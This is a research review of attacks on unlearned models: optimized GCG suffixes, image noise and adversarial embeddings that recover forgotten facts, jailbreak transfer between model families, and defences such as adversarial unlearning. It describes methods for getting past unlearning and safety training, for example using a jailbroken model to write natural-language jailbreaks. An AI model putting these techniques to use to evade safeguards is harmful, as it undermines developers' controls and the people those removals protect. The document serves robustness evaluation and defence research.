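ReLAPSe did not search for prompts on one model and then test them on another, but this experiment has been done with language models. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues introduced the Dynamic Unlearning Attack, which searches for a suffix (a short string of tokens added after a question) that makes an unlearned model give the forgotten answer. They ran the search once on the unlearned model and once on the original model, then compared the two suffixes on the unlearned model.

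### The suffix and the model that scores it

Write $q$ for the question, $s$ for the suffix and $a_1, \dots, a_H$ for the tokens of the forgotten answer. The search looks for

$$\min_s\; -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log P_\phi(a_i \mid q, s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}),$$

where $P_\phi$ is the probability that a model with weights $\phi$ gives to the next token. The sum is small when the model is likely to produce the whole answer. To minimize it, Yuan and colleagues adapt GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a gradient-guided search over replacement tokens that others had developed to get past the refusals of safety-trained models. The search optimizes a single suffix on several questions at once so that it also works on others.

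The two settings differ only in $\phi$. "Attack Unlearned" uses the weights of the unlearned model, which makes it a white-box attack. "Attack Original" uses the weights from before unlearning, so it is a transfer attack with one surrogate.

The original model may seem a strange place to search for an adversarial suffix, because it hasn't forgotten anything. Suppose it gives the answer a probability of 0.90, and a suffix raises this to 0.99. The loss falls only from 0.105 to 0.010, and neither number reflects what unlearning changed. If the unlearned model gives the same answer a probability of 0.01, its loss starts at 4.6, and a search on that model can work directly against whatever suppresses the answer.

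The original model probably leaves more room for improvement than this example suggests. A chat model tends to reply in full sentences, while the objective rewards a suffix that makes it start with the answer. In Yuan and colleagues' examples, the original model outputs a full sentence stating that Stephen King's family settled in Durham, Maine, while the unlearned model under attack gives only the place name. So a suffix found on the original model may partly be an instruction to answer briefly and directly.

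### Three levels of generalization

The search needs questions with known answers. Yuan and colleagues vary how closely these resemble the questions in the final test.

| Level | Questions used in the search | Questions used in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within query | The test questions themselves | The same questions |
| Cross query | New questions about the forgotten subject, written by GPT-4 | The benchmark's questions about that subject |
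| Cross target | Questions about five other subjects | The benchmark's questions about the forgotten subject |

The first level is little use for extracting a secret, since the search already requires the answer. An auditor can use it to check whether the unlearned model can still produce a known answer. But the attack might succeed only because the suffix contains hints to the answers used in the search. Searching for one suffix that works on several questions makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

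The second level largely removes the problem, as long as the new questions don't share answers with the test, because a suffix can hardly supply a fact that wasn't used in its search. The third level goes further, because the attacker doesn't even know which subject the model was supposed to forget. These levels can therefore partly replace a control model, which Yuan and colleagues didn't use. However, they don't rule out that a suffix could raise the score by making the model guess where it would otherwise have declined to answer.

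At the third level, even the "Attack Unlearned" setting involves transfer. Yuan and colleagues prepared these suffixes on five additional unlearned models, using questions about the subject each had unlearned, and tested them on models that had unlearned other subjects. The search did not use the target's weights. This resembles an attacker running a known unlearning method on a public model and attacking the results, though here the attacker's copies and the target came from the same laboratory and the same training recipe.

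### Ten models that each forgot one subject

The attack experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning real-world knowledge. Yuan and colleagues used NPO to make ten unlearned models, each meant to forget a different subject, and averaged the results.

RWKU includes three kinds of questions about each subject: fill-in-the-blank questions, such as one about the title of Stephen King's memoir about writing, direct questions, and questions worded to get around the unlearning. The benchmark supplies no forget set, so Yuan and colleagues had the original model write about each subject and trained on those texts. The texts may well have omitted facts that the model had learned, in which case unlearning never addressed those facts directly. Some of the answers that an unlearned model still gives could draw on them.

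For comparison, they also had GPT-4 rewrite each test question by hand-designed rules, which they call a static attack. They chose the most effective of RWKU's nine types of adversarial wording, prefix injection, which puts a request or some context in front of the question. In one rewritten question, the user claims to be writing a biography of Stephen King. When asked which collection of novellas marked King's departure from horror, the unlearned model named the wrong book. It gave a different wrong title under the static attack and the correct one, *Different Seasons*, with the optimized suffix.

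### The gain over asking directly

The results are ROUGE-L recall scores, plotted over 100 search steps. The largest gain over plain questions was 15.25 points, under the easiest conditions, when the search used both the unlearned model and the test questions. The plot covers scores from 40 to 58, so for a gain this large to fit, the no-attack baseline must have been between 40 and about 43, and the best score under attack between about 55 and 58.

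In a separate table in the same paper, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on RWKU's questions about the subjects to be forgotten fell from 76.9 before unlearning to 40.3 after plain NPO. If the plotted experiment used similar models and questions, the attack recovered about two fifths of that drop.

The suffixes found on the original model did about as well as those found on the unlearned model, and slightly better at the cross-query level. Yuan and colleagues describe the curves as almost equivalent and give no separate figure for the gain from transfer. The white-box attack itself became weaker when the test questions or the subject were unknown, so the two settings were close at the harder levels partly because both gained less. Both still beat the static attack.

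The phrase "maximum performance increase" does not make clear how an attacker would get the full gain. If 15.25 points is the peak of the curve, an attacker can reach it only by testing the suffix on the target at many steps. That is fair for a white-box attack, but in a transfer attack the attacker has to decide when to stop without testing on the target.

### What the 55.2% measures

Yuan and colleagues write in the abstract that the attack recovers unlearned knowledge "in 55.2% of the questions" without access to the unlearned model's parameters. In the introduction, they give 54% for what seems to be the same result. Both figures remained in the version published at AAAI 2025.

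Neither version reports a count of questions answered correctly under attack. The plot shows average overlap with the reference answers, and 55.2 is near the top of its range. The 55.2% is most likely a mean ROUGE-L recall that the abstract describes as a share of questions.

The difference can be large. Let $r_i$ be the overlap for question $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $R$ be the mean. If a question counts as answered when its overlap is at least $\tau$, the share $m$ of answered questions satisfies

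$$\frac{R-\tau}{1-\tau} \;\le\; m \;\le\; \frac{R}{\tau} \qquad (0<\tau<1),$$

except that $m$ also can't go below 0 or above 1. With $R = 0.552$ and a threshold of one half, anything from about 10% to 100% of the questions could count as answered. If an answer has to match completely, the share is at most 55.2% and could be zero.

Overlap is also an imperfect sign of knowledge. If the right answer were *The Lighthouse at Dawn* and the model said *The Harbour at Dawn*, it would score 75% for getting three of the four words in order. The correct reply "NYC" would score zero against "New York City". The published examples suggest that RWKU's answers are mostly short names and titles, so the average score may be fairly close to the share of correct answers. Confirming this would require judging each reply.

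The unlearned models already scored 40 to 43 on plain questions, so the attack added about 12 to 15 points. Even if the 55.2% were a true share, it would therefore overstate what the attack recovered. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, reports that the attack can recover "54% of the forgetting knowledge" without the model's parameters, which treats the whole score as the effect of the suffix.

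### A surrogate that is the target's direct ancestor

Yuan and colleagues' transfer result depends on an unusually good surrogate, the original model. Each target began as an exact copy of that model, and unlearning adjusted its weights with a short run of training, so the two share an architecture, a tokenizer and nearly all their knowledge. An attacker has this advantage only when the original model is public.

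Yuan and colleagues also applied their unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, but they do not report testing whether a suffix found on the original Llama 3 also works, unchanged, on an unlearned Llama 3.1. This harder test would have shown whether a closely related model is a good enough surrogate. They also report no such test with a model from another developer.

They also attacked only models unlearned with NPO and its hardened variant. NPO works on the output, while Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) intervenes earlier, at one of the model's layers. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, give its loss as

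$$\alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|z_\theta^f - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|z_\theta^r - z_{\theta_0}^r\big\|^2.$$

Here $z^f$ and $z^r$ are the model's internal representations of text to forget and text to retain, $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets its length, and $\theta_0$ is the original weights. The first term scrambles the representations of text to forget, and the second keeps the representations of text to retain close to those of the original model.

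Dang and colleagues argue that the two approaches come to much the same thing. Suppose that scrambling adds a small random vector with variance $\mu$ in each direction to the representation. A second-order approximation then gives an expected loss on the forgotten text of about

$$\ell + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss before scrambling and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. If the loss curves upwards around that point, the extra term is positive, so scrambling raises the loss on forgotten text, as NPO does. But the argument needs small noise and a locally convex loss, and RMU may push representations a long way. It also concerns the average effect of unlearning. Two models can have the same high loss on a question and still respond differently to the same suffix, so the near-equality that Yuan and colleagues found for NPO can't simply be assumed for RMU.

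### Hardened unlearning

Yuan and colleagues used their findings to design a defence called latent adversarial unlearning. The developer attacks the model during unlearning and trains it to withstand each attack. Searching for suffixes at every training step would be slow, so the attack adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the model's internal representation at one layer:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\kappa}\; L_\theta(a \mid q, \delta)\Big].$$

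$L_\theta$ is the model's error on the forgotten answer. The inner step searches for a vector, no longer than $\kappa$, that restores the answer, and the outer step changes the weights to keep the error high despite that vector. The method is called AdvGA when applied to gradient ascent (GA), and AdvNPO adds the same inner search to NPO's loss. Han and colleagues' loop for image generators alternates in the same way, except that there the attacker does the erasing to find better attacks.

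They added the vector at layer 4 and ran the inner search for six steps. In a test on one unlearned model, early layers worked best, and perturbing the word embeddings had no effect. Even a random, unoptimized vector made the model forget more than plain unlearning did, so part of the benefit may come from training with noise.

The scores below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct without any suffix. The neighbouring questions cover related facts that the model should keep, such as the names of Harry Potter's friends when it has to forget J.K. Rowling.

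| Model | Forgotten subjects, all questions | Forgotten subjects, adversarial wording only | Neighbouring knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| GA | 68.4 | 68.5 | 79.8 |
| AdvGA | 57.2 | 60.5 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 35.3 | 75.1 |
| AdvNPO | 15.5 | 12.0 | 63.3 |

AdvNPO forgets far more than NPO but loses about 12 points on neighbouring knowledge. AdvGA improves on GA but still answers most questions about what it should have forgotten.

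The suffix attack was repeated only against AdvNPO, again with ten models, and only at the within-query level, so AdvGA's resistance to optimized suffixes is unknown. The attack raised the score of plain NPO by nearly twice as much as that of AdvNPO. If that means AdvNPO gained about 8 points, and its baseline was close to the 15.5 in the table, the attacked AdvNPO models would still have scored well below unattacked plain NPO models.

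Suffixes from the original model gained little on the hardened AdvNPO models at any point in the search, while suffixes made on those models themselves did better. So the original model's near-perfect performance as a surrogate for plain NPO did not carry over when the developer changed the unlearning method. A tester who had tried only transferred suffixes would have underestimated how much AdvNPO could still reveal.

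### Suffixes found on the unlearned model

Most other attacks on unlearned language models run their search on the target model itself. Their results show how much a thorough search can extract, but not whether an outsider could have prepared the attack on another model.

*Harry Potter is Still Here!* (To and Le, 2025) introduces LURK, which also builds on GCG but doesn't need the correct answers. The search pushes the unlearned model to open its reply with a phrase about a famous wizard, and after each step a commercial language model checks the reply for terms unique to the Harry Potter books. The search stops as soon as the checker finds one that wasn't in the question. To and Le report the share of 251 prompts for which a reference to the books appeared.

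GA and NPO had to be left out because, on a forget set of 3.1 million tokens, both methods ruined the models' ability to produce text. That left WHP and task vectors (TV). WHP, named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter*, retrains the model on text in which generic terms replace those specific to the books. TV subtracts the change in weights that training on the forget set would cause. The table gives the leakage rates, in percent, before and after the attack.

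| Base model | Original model, no attack | WHP | TV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.0 | 0.0 → 5.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.7 | 0.0 → 8.4 | 0.4 → 4.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 69.7 | 15.5 → 53.4 | 29.1 → 79.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6 | 22.7 → 67.3 | 45.8 → 84.9 |

(For TV on Llama 2 7B, the paper prints 0.04 as the rate before the attack. One prompt out of 251 is 0.4%, so this is presumably a misplaced decimal point.)

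To and Le conclude that the models conceal the books instead of forgetting them. The attack greatly increases leakage from the two bigger models, but in four cases the unlearned model under attack mentioned the books more often than the original model did without an attack, so the attack must do something besides undoing the unlearning. One reason is that each prompt gets many tries under attack and only one without. Another may be the opening phrase. The example in the paper contains the name Harry Potter, so a model that merely repeated it would have produced a reference. To and Le had a suitable control, a language model not trained on the books. They used it to judge the quality of forgetting but don't report its leakage rate.

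Dang and colleagues cite some better-known attacks by Łucki and colleagues, who recovered unlearned knowledge by removing or steering directions in a model's internal representations, and by fine-tuning it on unrelated tasks. Both methods require the unlearned model's weights, and neither produces a prompt that an attacker could use on another model.

### Image noise that works on new pictures

The Stealthy Unlearning Attack (*SUA*; Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models that answer questions about pictures. The attacker searches for a single noise pattern that, when added to any picture, makes an unlearned model reveal what it was meant to forget about the person shown. No pixel may change by more than 12 on the 0–255 scale, so the picture looks almost the same. Other terms in the objective keep the noise effective after a denoising filter and make it harder to detect.

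Zhang and colleagues trained each model on profiles of fictional people, then had it unlearn some of the profiles. They optimized the noise on 600 samples from the forget set and tested it on 600 others. The table shows the percentage of blanks that LLaVA-1.5-7B, a public vision-language model, filled in correctly. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on material the model should keep.

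| Attack | Unlearned with gradient difference | Unlearned with NPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.67 | 7.33 |
| Random noise | 4.33 | 9.67 |
| SUA, using only the target's output scores | 7.83 | 12.83 |
| SUA, using the target's weights | 20.67 | 22.23 |

The original model reached 56% accuracy on this task, so the white-box attack recovered about a third of the accuracy that gradient difference had removed. A suffix of ten optimized tokens without noise reached only 7.17%. On Idefics2-8B, a second public model, SUA raised accuracy from 5.33% to 23.5%.

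The noise is unlikely to contain the answers. It worked on samples not used in the search, and a pattern learned from as few as one to ten samples was effective. A single sample can't encode the occupations and home towns of hundreds of people. The noise could still make the model more likely to answer questions in general, and Zhang and colleagues found signs of this. On profiles the model was supposed to keep, the noise raised accuracy from 26.33% to 28.67%, and they suggest that it encourages the model to follow instructions. But accuracy rose by only about 2 points on these profiles, compared with 17 on forgotten ones, so this can hardly be the whole effect. Yuan and colleagues report no such comparison for their suffixes, though they could easily have made one with RWKU's neighbouring questions.

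"Unseen" in this study refers to samples, not models. Zhang and colleagues attacked two models and two unlearning methods, but they do not report testing noise optimized on one unlearned model, unchanged, on another. The version of the attack that works without access to the weights has to query the target for its output scores, and they describe an attack that uses only the final text as an open problem. The direct counterpart to Yuan and colleagues' experiment would be to optimize noise on the original LLaVA and test it on the unlearned one.

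### Transfer between model families

More recent papers mostly run the search on the target model itself. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), for example, describes a GCG search on the freshly unlearned model, with a success rate computed over just five question-answer pairs. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, includes SUA and describes optimized suffixes for testers who have either the weights or the output scores.

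*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports transfer, but for an attack with the opposite aim, in which the attacker gets a provider to unlearn chosen material to damage related knowledge as well. Choosing the material with another model from the same family reliably caused damage in all three domains tested, and using a stronger model from that family could match or exceed the white-box result.

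None of these studies reports a suffix or noise pattern that was found on one model family and recovered forgotten knowledge from another. For language models, the evidence that reactivation attacks transfer comes from Yuan and colleagues' experiments, in which every surrogate was either the target's original model or another unlearned version of that model.

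## Why attacks transfer and when they fail

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, suffixes found using the original language model worked about as well on its unlearned version as suffixes found using the unlearned version itself. But the two models have so much in common that this result fits several explanations of why the suffixes transferred, and their predictions differ only when the surrogate and the target have less in common.

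### Competing explanations

One explanation for transfer is that the models share a common ancestor. If unlearning changes a model only slightly, most inputs should have nearly the same effect before and after. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* with jailbreaks, inputs that make a safety-trained model give harmful answers it would otherwise refuse. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved checkpoints along the way, which gave them 13 related models. Each attack placed 80 learned embeddings before a harmful request. Attacks prepared on one of these models often did as well on the others, but hardly any worked across independently developed models.

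Sharing a base model doesn't guarantee transfer, though. In Chin and colleagues' tests, the same Ring-A-Bell prompts worked about a quarter of the time on some protected versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and never on Receler.

Attacks might transfer even between models with separate origins if the models share a component. Consistent with this, Ring-A-Bell's prompts did poorly on AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder that Ring-A-Bell's search relies on. The evidence is clearer for image encoders. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) tested attacks that slightly change a picture so that a generator can no longer edit it as instructed. The scores below measure how well the edited picture matches the instruction, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

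| Attack prepared on | Part attacked | Score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Score on Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | None | 34.74 | 32.03 |
| Version 1.5 | Image encoder | 33.82 | 30.65 |
| Version 2.1 | Image encoder | 33.84 | 30.62 |
| Version 1.5 | Denoiser | 29.89 | 28.48 |
| Version 2.1 | Denoiser | 33.94 | 27.98 |

Attacks on the image encoder did the same damage whichever version the attacker had used, as expected if both versions have nearly the same encoder. Attacks on the denoiser transferred well from version 1.5 to version 2.1 but barely in the other direction. The paper attributes this to inheritance, assuming that the developers trained each version starting from the previous one. It gives no evidence for this, and the assumption is doubtful for version 2.1, which has a different text encoder from version 1.5. These attacks also only had to spoil a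 picture, which is easier than recovering a particular concept.

Separately trained models might also come to represent the world in similar ways, because they learn from similar data. Gupta and colleagues cite the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which holds that internal representations converge as models grow. This convergence would help explain why GCG suffixes found on public language models have worked on commercial ones from several companies. The suffixes may instead have worked because those companies left the same gap in their safety training.

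The same could be true of unlearning. Most erasure methods specify a concept by its usual name, so they may all miss the same indirect descriptions or, on Han and colleagues' account, the same distant embeddings. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) similarly finds that most safety defences focus on openly malicious prompts and neglect adversarial ones.

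But the gap varies by method. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), Ring-A-Bell recovered nudity 53.13% of the time from a generator erased with EAP and 45.68% from one erased with ESD, but only 1.38% with Receler and 0.20% with ACE. The paper also proposes a different way to sample noise during erasure, which lowered the rate to 32.38% for EAP and 35.55% for ESD with the rest of each method unchanged. So the size of the gap depends on training details as well as on how the developer specifies the concept.

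An experiment could separate the four explanations. Suppose an attacker prepares text prompts on a generator whose developer erased a concept by its name, then tries them on four targets. For each explanation, the table shows where the prompts should work if it alone were true.

| Target | Common ancestor | Shared text encoder | Similar representations | Same gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
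| Same original model, erased by another principle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separately trained, same text encoder, erased by another principle | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separately trained, own text encoder, erased by another principle | No | No | Yes | No |
| Separately trained, own text encoder, erased by name | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Each row differs from the one above it in one way. If the transfer rate fell from the first row to the second, that would suggest that transfer depends on ancestry, and a fall from the second to the third would suggest that it depends on the encoder. A rise from the third to the fourth would suggest a common gap. The tester would also need to run a white-box attack on each target to check that the concept is still recoverable, since no prompt can recover a concept that the erasure has removed completely.

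Zhang and colleagues' test of UnlearnDiffAtk comes closest to this design. Their prompts worked far less often on FMN versions of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 than on an FMN version of 1.4. But the ancestor model and the text encoder changed together, so either or both could have caused the drop.

### Attacks on inputs and on representations

Whichever explanation holds, the form of an attack limits which models it can transfer to. Any model that accepts text can process a text prompt, but an embedding from one model may represent something different in a separately trained model, even if it has the right number of dimensions.

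Gupta and colleagues show why with two idealized networks. The first turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ numbers, $\phi(x)$, and outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second stores the same information in different coordinates, as $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, and reads it out with $Q^{T}w$. The two always give the same output, because

$$(Q^{T}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x).$$

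Any change to $x$ therefore has exactly the same effect on both. If the attacker instead adds a vector $\delta$ to the internal representation, the first output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. These can be very different. Suppose $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the most damaging vector of its length for the first network. The effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, then has an average size of about

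$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}},$$

and it has the wrong sign half the time. With 768 numbers, that comes to about 3%.

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. The proof that attacks on inputs transfer perfectly also assumes that both networks respond identically to every input, but unlearning is meant to change the model's responses to some of them. Mismatched coordinates can't stop a text prompt from transferring, but the target model may still process the words differently.

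The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random starting weights. Changes to the pixels caused the chosen error in other classifiers about as often as in the attacked ones, or slightly less often. Changes to the internal layers rarely transferred, although some changes to the first layer did. Attacking up to seven classifiers at once didn't help.

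They then tested embedding attacks on eight independently developed language models, divided into three groups whose members had embeddings of the same length. The attacks almost always failed on models other than the one attacked. But success also varied a lot between repeated searches on the same model, so the evidence is weaker than for the classifiers.

Gupta and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of the same text. Average cosine similarity was above 0.9 among the fine-tuned relatives and below 0.05 for independent models. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) exceeded 0.99 for the relatives but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. CKA ignores rotations, so it can be high for two models that organize information alike but use different coordinates. If representations converge only in this looser sense, text attacks may transfer more easily as models grow,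 but embedding attacks may not.

Adversarial embeddings are more likely to transfer between unlearned copies of one model, such as Han and colleagues' targets, because the copies' embedding coordinates probably stay close together. For other targets, an attacker might try to turn an embedding into words.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, found that replacing each embedding with the nearest word doesn't produce an effective attack. This matters because their embeddings worked very well in their original form. On 55 questions about Harry Potter, the accuracy of a Llama 2 model unlearned with WHP rose from 3.6% to 30.9%, compared with 34.5% for the original model. (The attack got up to 20 tries per question. Sampling 100 answers without any attack found 27.8% of the correct answers.)

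They also produced text prompts indirectly, by using embeddings to jailbreak Llama 2 and then asking it to write jailbreaks in ordinary language. With 200 of these prompts per request, they got past the safety training for 43.6% of harmful requests that had not been used in the search. Without the embeddings, Llama 2 generally refused to write such prompts. An attacker might similarly get an unlearned surrogate to write questions that draw out forgotten knowledge, which could then be given to any model as text, but this experiment tested only jailbreaks.

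### Images that did not transfer between vision-language models

Image attacks, like text attacks, seem transferable because any model that accepts images can open the same file. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether they transfer between more than 40 public models. Each model consisted of an image encoder, a language model and a small connector network that converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. The researchers searched for a single image that would make a model comply with many different harmful requests.

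One study used pictures to attack 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded on its target, but the pictures had little or no effect on the other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model. The study then optimized one picture on eight models together and repeated this with two other sets of eight. Each picture jailbroke all eight models in its set and none outside it.

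Transfer appeared only between very similar models. In one test, four models started from the same weights and differed only in that three of them received extra training data. A picture prepared on the fourth raised the other three models' scores for answers that were both harmful and helpful from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the attacked model was 87.5%. More training weakened the effect. A picture prepared on a model after one pass through its training data raised the same model's score after three passes only from about 30% to about 40%.

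In the most revealing failure, two models started from identical weights, but the developers of one trained its connector alone before training it together with the language model. Adversarial images didn't transfer to that model at all, even when the attackers used eight closely related models as surrogates. With the other targets, eight such surrogates brought the score close to its maximum. Starting from the same weights was therefore not enough for transfer when the connectors had been trained differently.

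Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that a picture may give the search too much freedom. A suffix of 20 tokens has around $10^{100}$ possible values, while one of their pictures has about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$. With that many choices, a search can succeed on eight surrogates by using features that no other model shares.

Gupta and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 study, emphasize the connector more. They argue that it maps images to coordinates specific to each model, so an adversarial image acts like an attack on the model's representation. To test this, they searched for text suffixes on pairs of models from a family of 16 and tried them on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model. Sharing an image encoder made little or no difference. They also optimized the image's representation after the connector,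 and those attacks did transfer.

The explanation has to allow for picture attacks that do transfer. When Liu and colleagues (2024) prepared images using public CLIP encoders, commercial models often described the object the attackers had chosen. Making a picture look like a cat to many models may be easier than using it to override safety training. A later paper, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), reports picture jailbreaks that transfer too. It attributes the earlier failures to an objective that let pictures overfit the surrogate. Its attack, UltraBreak, restricts the search and smooths the objective.

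These results suggest that transfer to an unlearned vision-language model depends on which parts the developer changed. Noise prepared on the original model has a fair chance of transferring if unlearning leaves the connector unchanged, but it may fail if the developer retrains the connector, even though the model still retains the material.

### Hardened models as surrogates

Transfer depends on the choice of surrogate as well as the form of the attack. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained classifiers made better surrogates than ordinary ones, especially against other adversarially trained classifiers. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, and the largest adversarially trained models in the target families averaged about 65% without an attack. Attack images made with ordinary surrogates lowered that accuracy by roughly 17 percentage points, while those made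 with adversarially trained surrogates lowered it by about 52.

To look for a reason, Awad and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture influenced a classifier's decision. For a picture of an ostrich, the hardened classifier relied on the head, body and legs, and the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. Many classifiers probably use the shape of an ostrich, so an attack that disrupts it should work on many of them. A few example pictures aren't enough to establish this, but it fits their finding that attacks made with ordinary surrogates also transferred well to larger models of the same family, which are likely to rely on similar details.

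There is less reason to expect the same benefit from a hardened unlearned model. Adversarial training pushes a classifier towards features that reliably identify an object, and other classifiers use those features too. Hardened unlearning instead blocks prompts that recover the forgotten material. The prompts that still work may exploit weaknesses peculiar to that model, in which case they would transfer poorly. Consistent with this, ICER's prompts from AdvUnlearn succeeded less often on each of the other protected generators than prompts from any other source. However, this result comes from one attack on one hardened model, and that model's retrained text encoder could also explain it.

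Results for transfer in the opposite direction, from ordinary models to hardened ones, look more similar across the two fields. Ordinary classifiers were poor surrogates for hardened ones, and the suffixes Yuan and colleagues derived from the original language model gained little on AdvNPO.

### Knowledge that is absent and inputs that are blocked

An attack can also fail because there is nothing left to recover. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) introduced NULLs, a type of model that makes this easier to achieve. In certain layers, some neurons are active for all text, and the rest form a pool of "sinks". Each source of text, such as one Wikipedia article, activates its own fixed random selection of sinks. In their Wikipedia model, each of these layers had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks.

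Information found in only one source tends to collect in that source's sinks. Updates from every other source interfere with storing it in the shared neurons, while each sink is active for only a fraction of the sources and so gets less interference. Once the sinks have stored the information, further training does little to store it in the shared neurons. To unlearn the source, the developer switches off its set of sinks.

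Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. They also trained an equally large model on the web text alone, which gave them the retrained model that most studies of unlearning lack. They then ran a GCG search on each for prompts that would make it reproduce passages from the books, and measured

$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{length of the passage}}{\text{length of the shortest prompt that produces it}}.$$

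If a 10-token prompt produces a 40-token passage, the ratio is 4. A long enough prompt might spell out the passage itself, so the comparison with the retrained model is essential. With the Harry Potter sinks off, the two models had similar ratios. The prompt search was white-box, which makes it a harder test than transferred prompts.

The model also resisted an attack that changes its weights. When Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned it on part of the books, it relearned them at about the same rate as the retrained model. A standard model unlearned with NPO recovered within 10 training steps.

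The NULLs paper doesn't report a transfer test, but NULLs would suit one very well. A tester could search for adversarial prompts with the sinks on (the surrogate) and try them with the sinks off (the target). Both models would have the same tokenizer and identical shared neurons, so it would be hard to blame a failed transfer on a poor surrogate.

The method requires a developer to define the sources before training, and Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle a request that doesn't match any of them. They also tested no model with more than 1 billion parameters. If the developer turns off the sinks without setting their weights to zero, anyone who obtains the full model could turn them on again.

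Some defences stop an attack without removing any knowledge from the model. Adaptive median smoothing, designed for unlearned image generators, leaves the generator's weights unchanged. It adds random noise to the representation of the prompt, with more noise for words closely related to the erased concept, and takes the median over several noisy versions. An adversarial prompt often depends on a precise combination of tokens, which the noise disturbs. If only three of nine noisy versions still bring back the concept, the median will mostly follow the other six.

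A simple change to the input can greatly weaken an attack. In the image-editing experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, randomly resizing and padding the attacked picture raised the score from 29.89 to 33.84, compared with 34.74 for a clean picture. A transferred attack is especially vulnerable to such changes if the attacker didn't know about them when preparing it.

An attacker who knows about the defence can include it in the search. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists four defences for text and vision-language models that add noise to an input or mask parts of it and then restore it. It found no published diffusion-based attack adapted to any of the four, although researchers had designed such attacks against a similar defence for images. The four defences may therefore be less robust than reported.

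A developer can check whether a defence is hiding retained knowledge by switching the defence off and repeating the attack. If the forgotten material returns, and the same input fails on a suitable control model, the unlearned model had kept the knowledge and the defence was blocking the input.

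## What a transferred attack shows about a closed model

A closed model's developer keeps its weights private, so users can only send it text through a website or programming interface and read the text it returns. They can't switch off its defences to see how it would respond without them.

Suppose an assessor thinks a company has made its chatbot unlearn a novel, and the chatbot replies that it doesn't know the book. The model may never have trained on the novel, or the company may have made the model unlearn it, trained the model to decline questions about it, or placed a filter between the model and its users. The reply could look the same in all four cases.

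### What outsiders can't see

An outsider cannot examine the model's weights or compare it with a model retrained without the novel. Often the developer has not said publicly what it removed, either. For example, *Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack* (Sinha, Baser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a developer replaces the old model with the unlearned one without telling users.

Some methods that researchers call unlearning leave the original weights unchanged. *CBD* (2026) proposes one for services that can reach a model only through its interface. The method trains a separate probe model and compares it with a frozen reference model. If the two behave very differently on a prompt, the prompt probably concerns the unwanted material. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that methods that work through added prompts or the decoding step also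 leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can recover the information immediately.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, describe a system that would be particularly hard to recognize from outside. Their sampler, GapVeil, uses both the original model, with weights $\theta_0$, and the unlearned one, with weights $\theta_u$. The original model drafts a reply $y$ of $n$ tokens to a question $x$, and the system computes

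$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_u}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big].$$

A large $G$ means the original model assigns the draft reply a much higher probability than the unlearned model does. The system then rejects the draft, blocks its content words and has the original model generate another. Users therefore always receive text from the original model, and the unlearned model only helps check it. If an adversarial prompt got forgotten material past this check, it would be evidence about the product but not about the unlearned weights. This difference matters to a researcher who wants to know whether an unlearning method removes knowledge, though it may not matter to a publisher who wants the novel out of the product.

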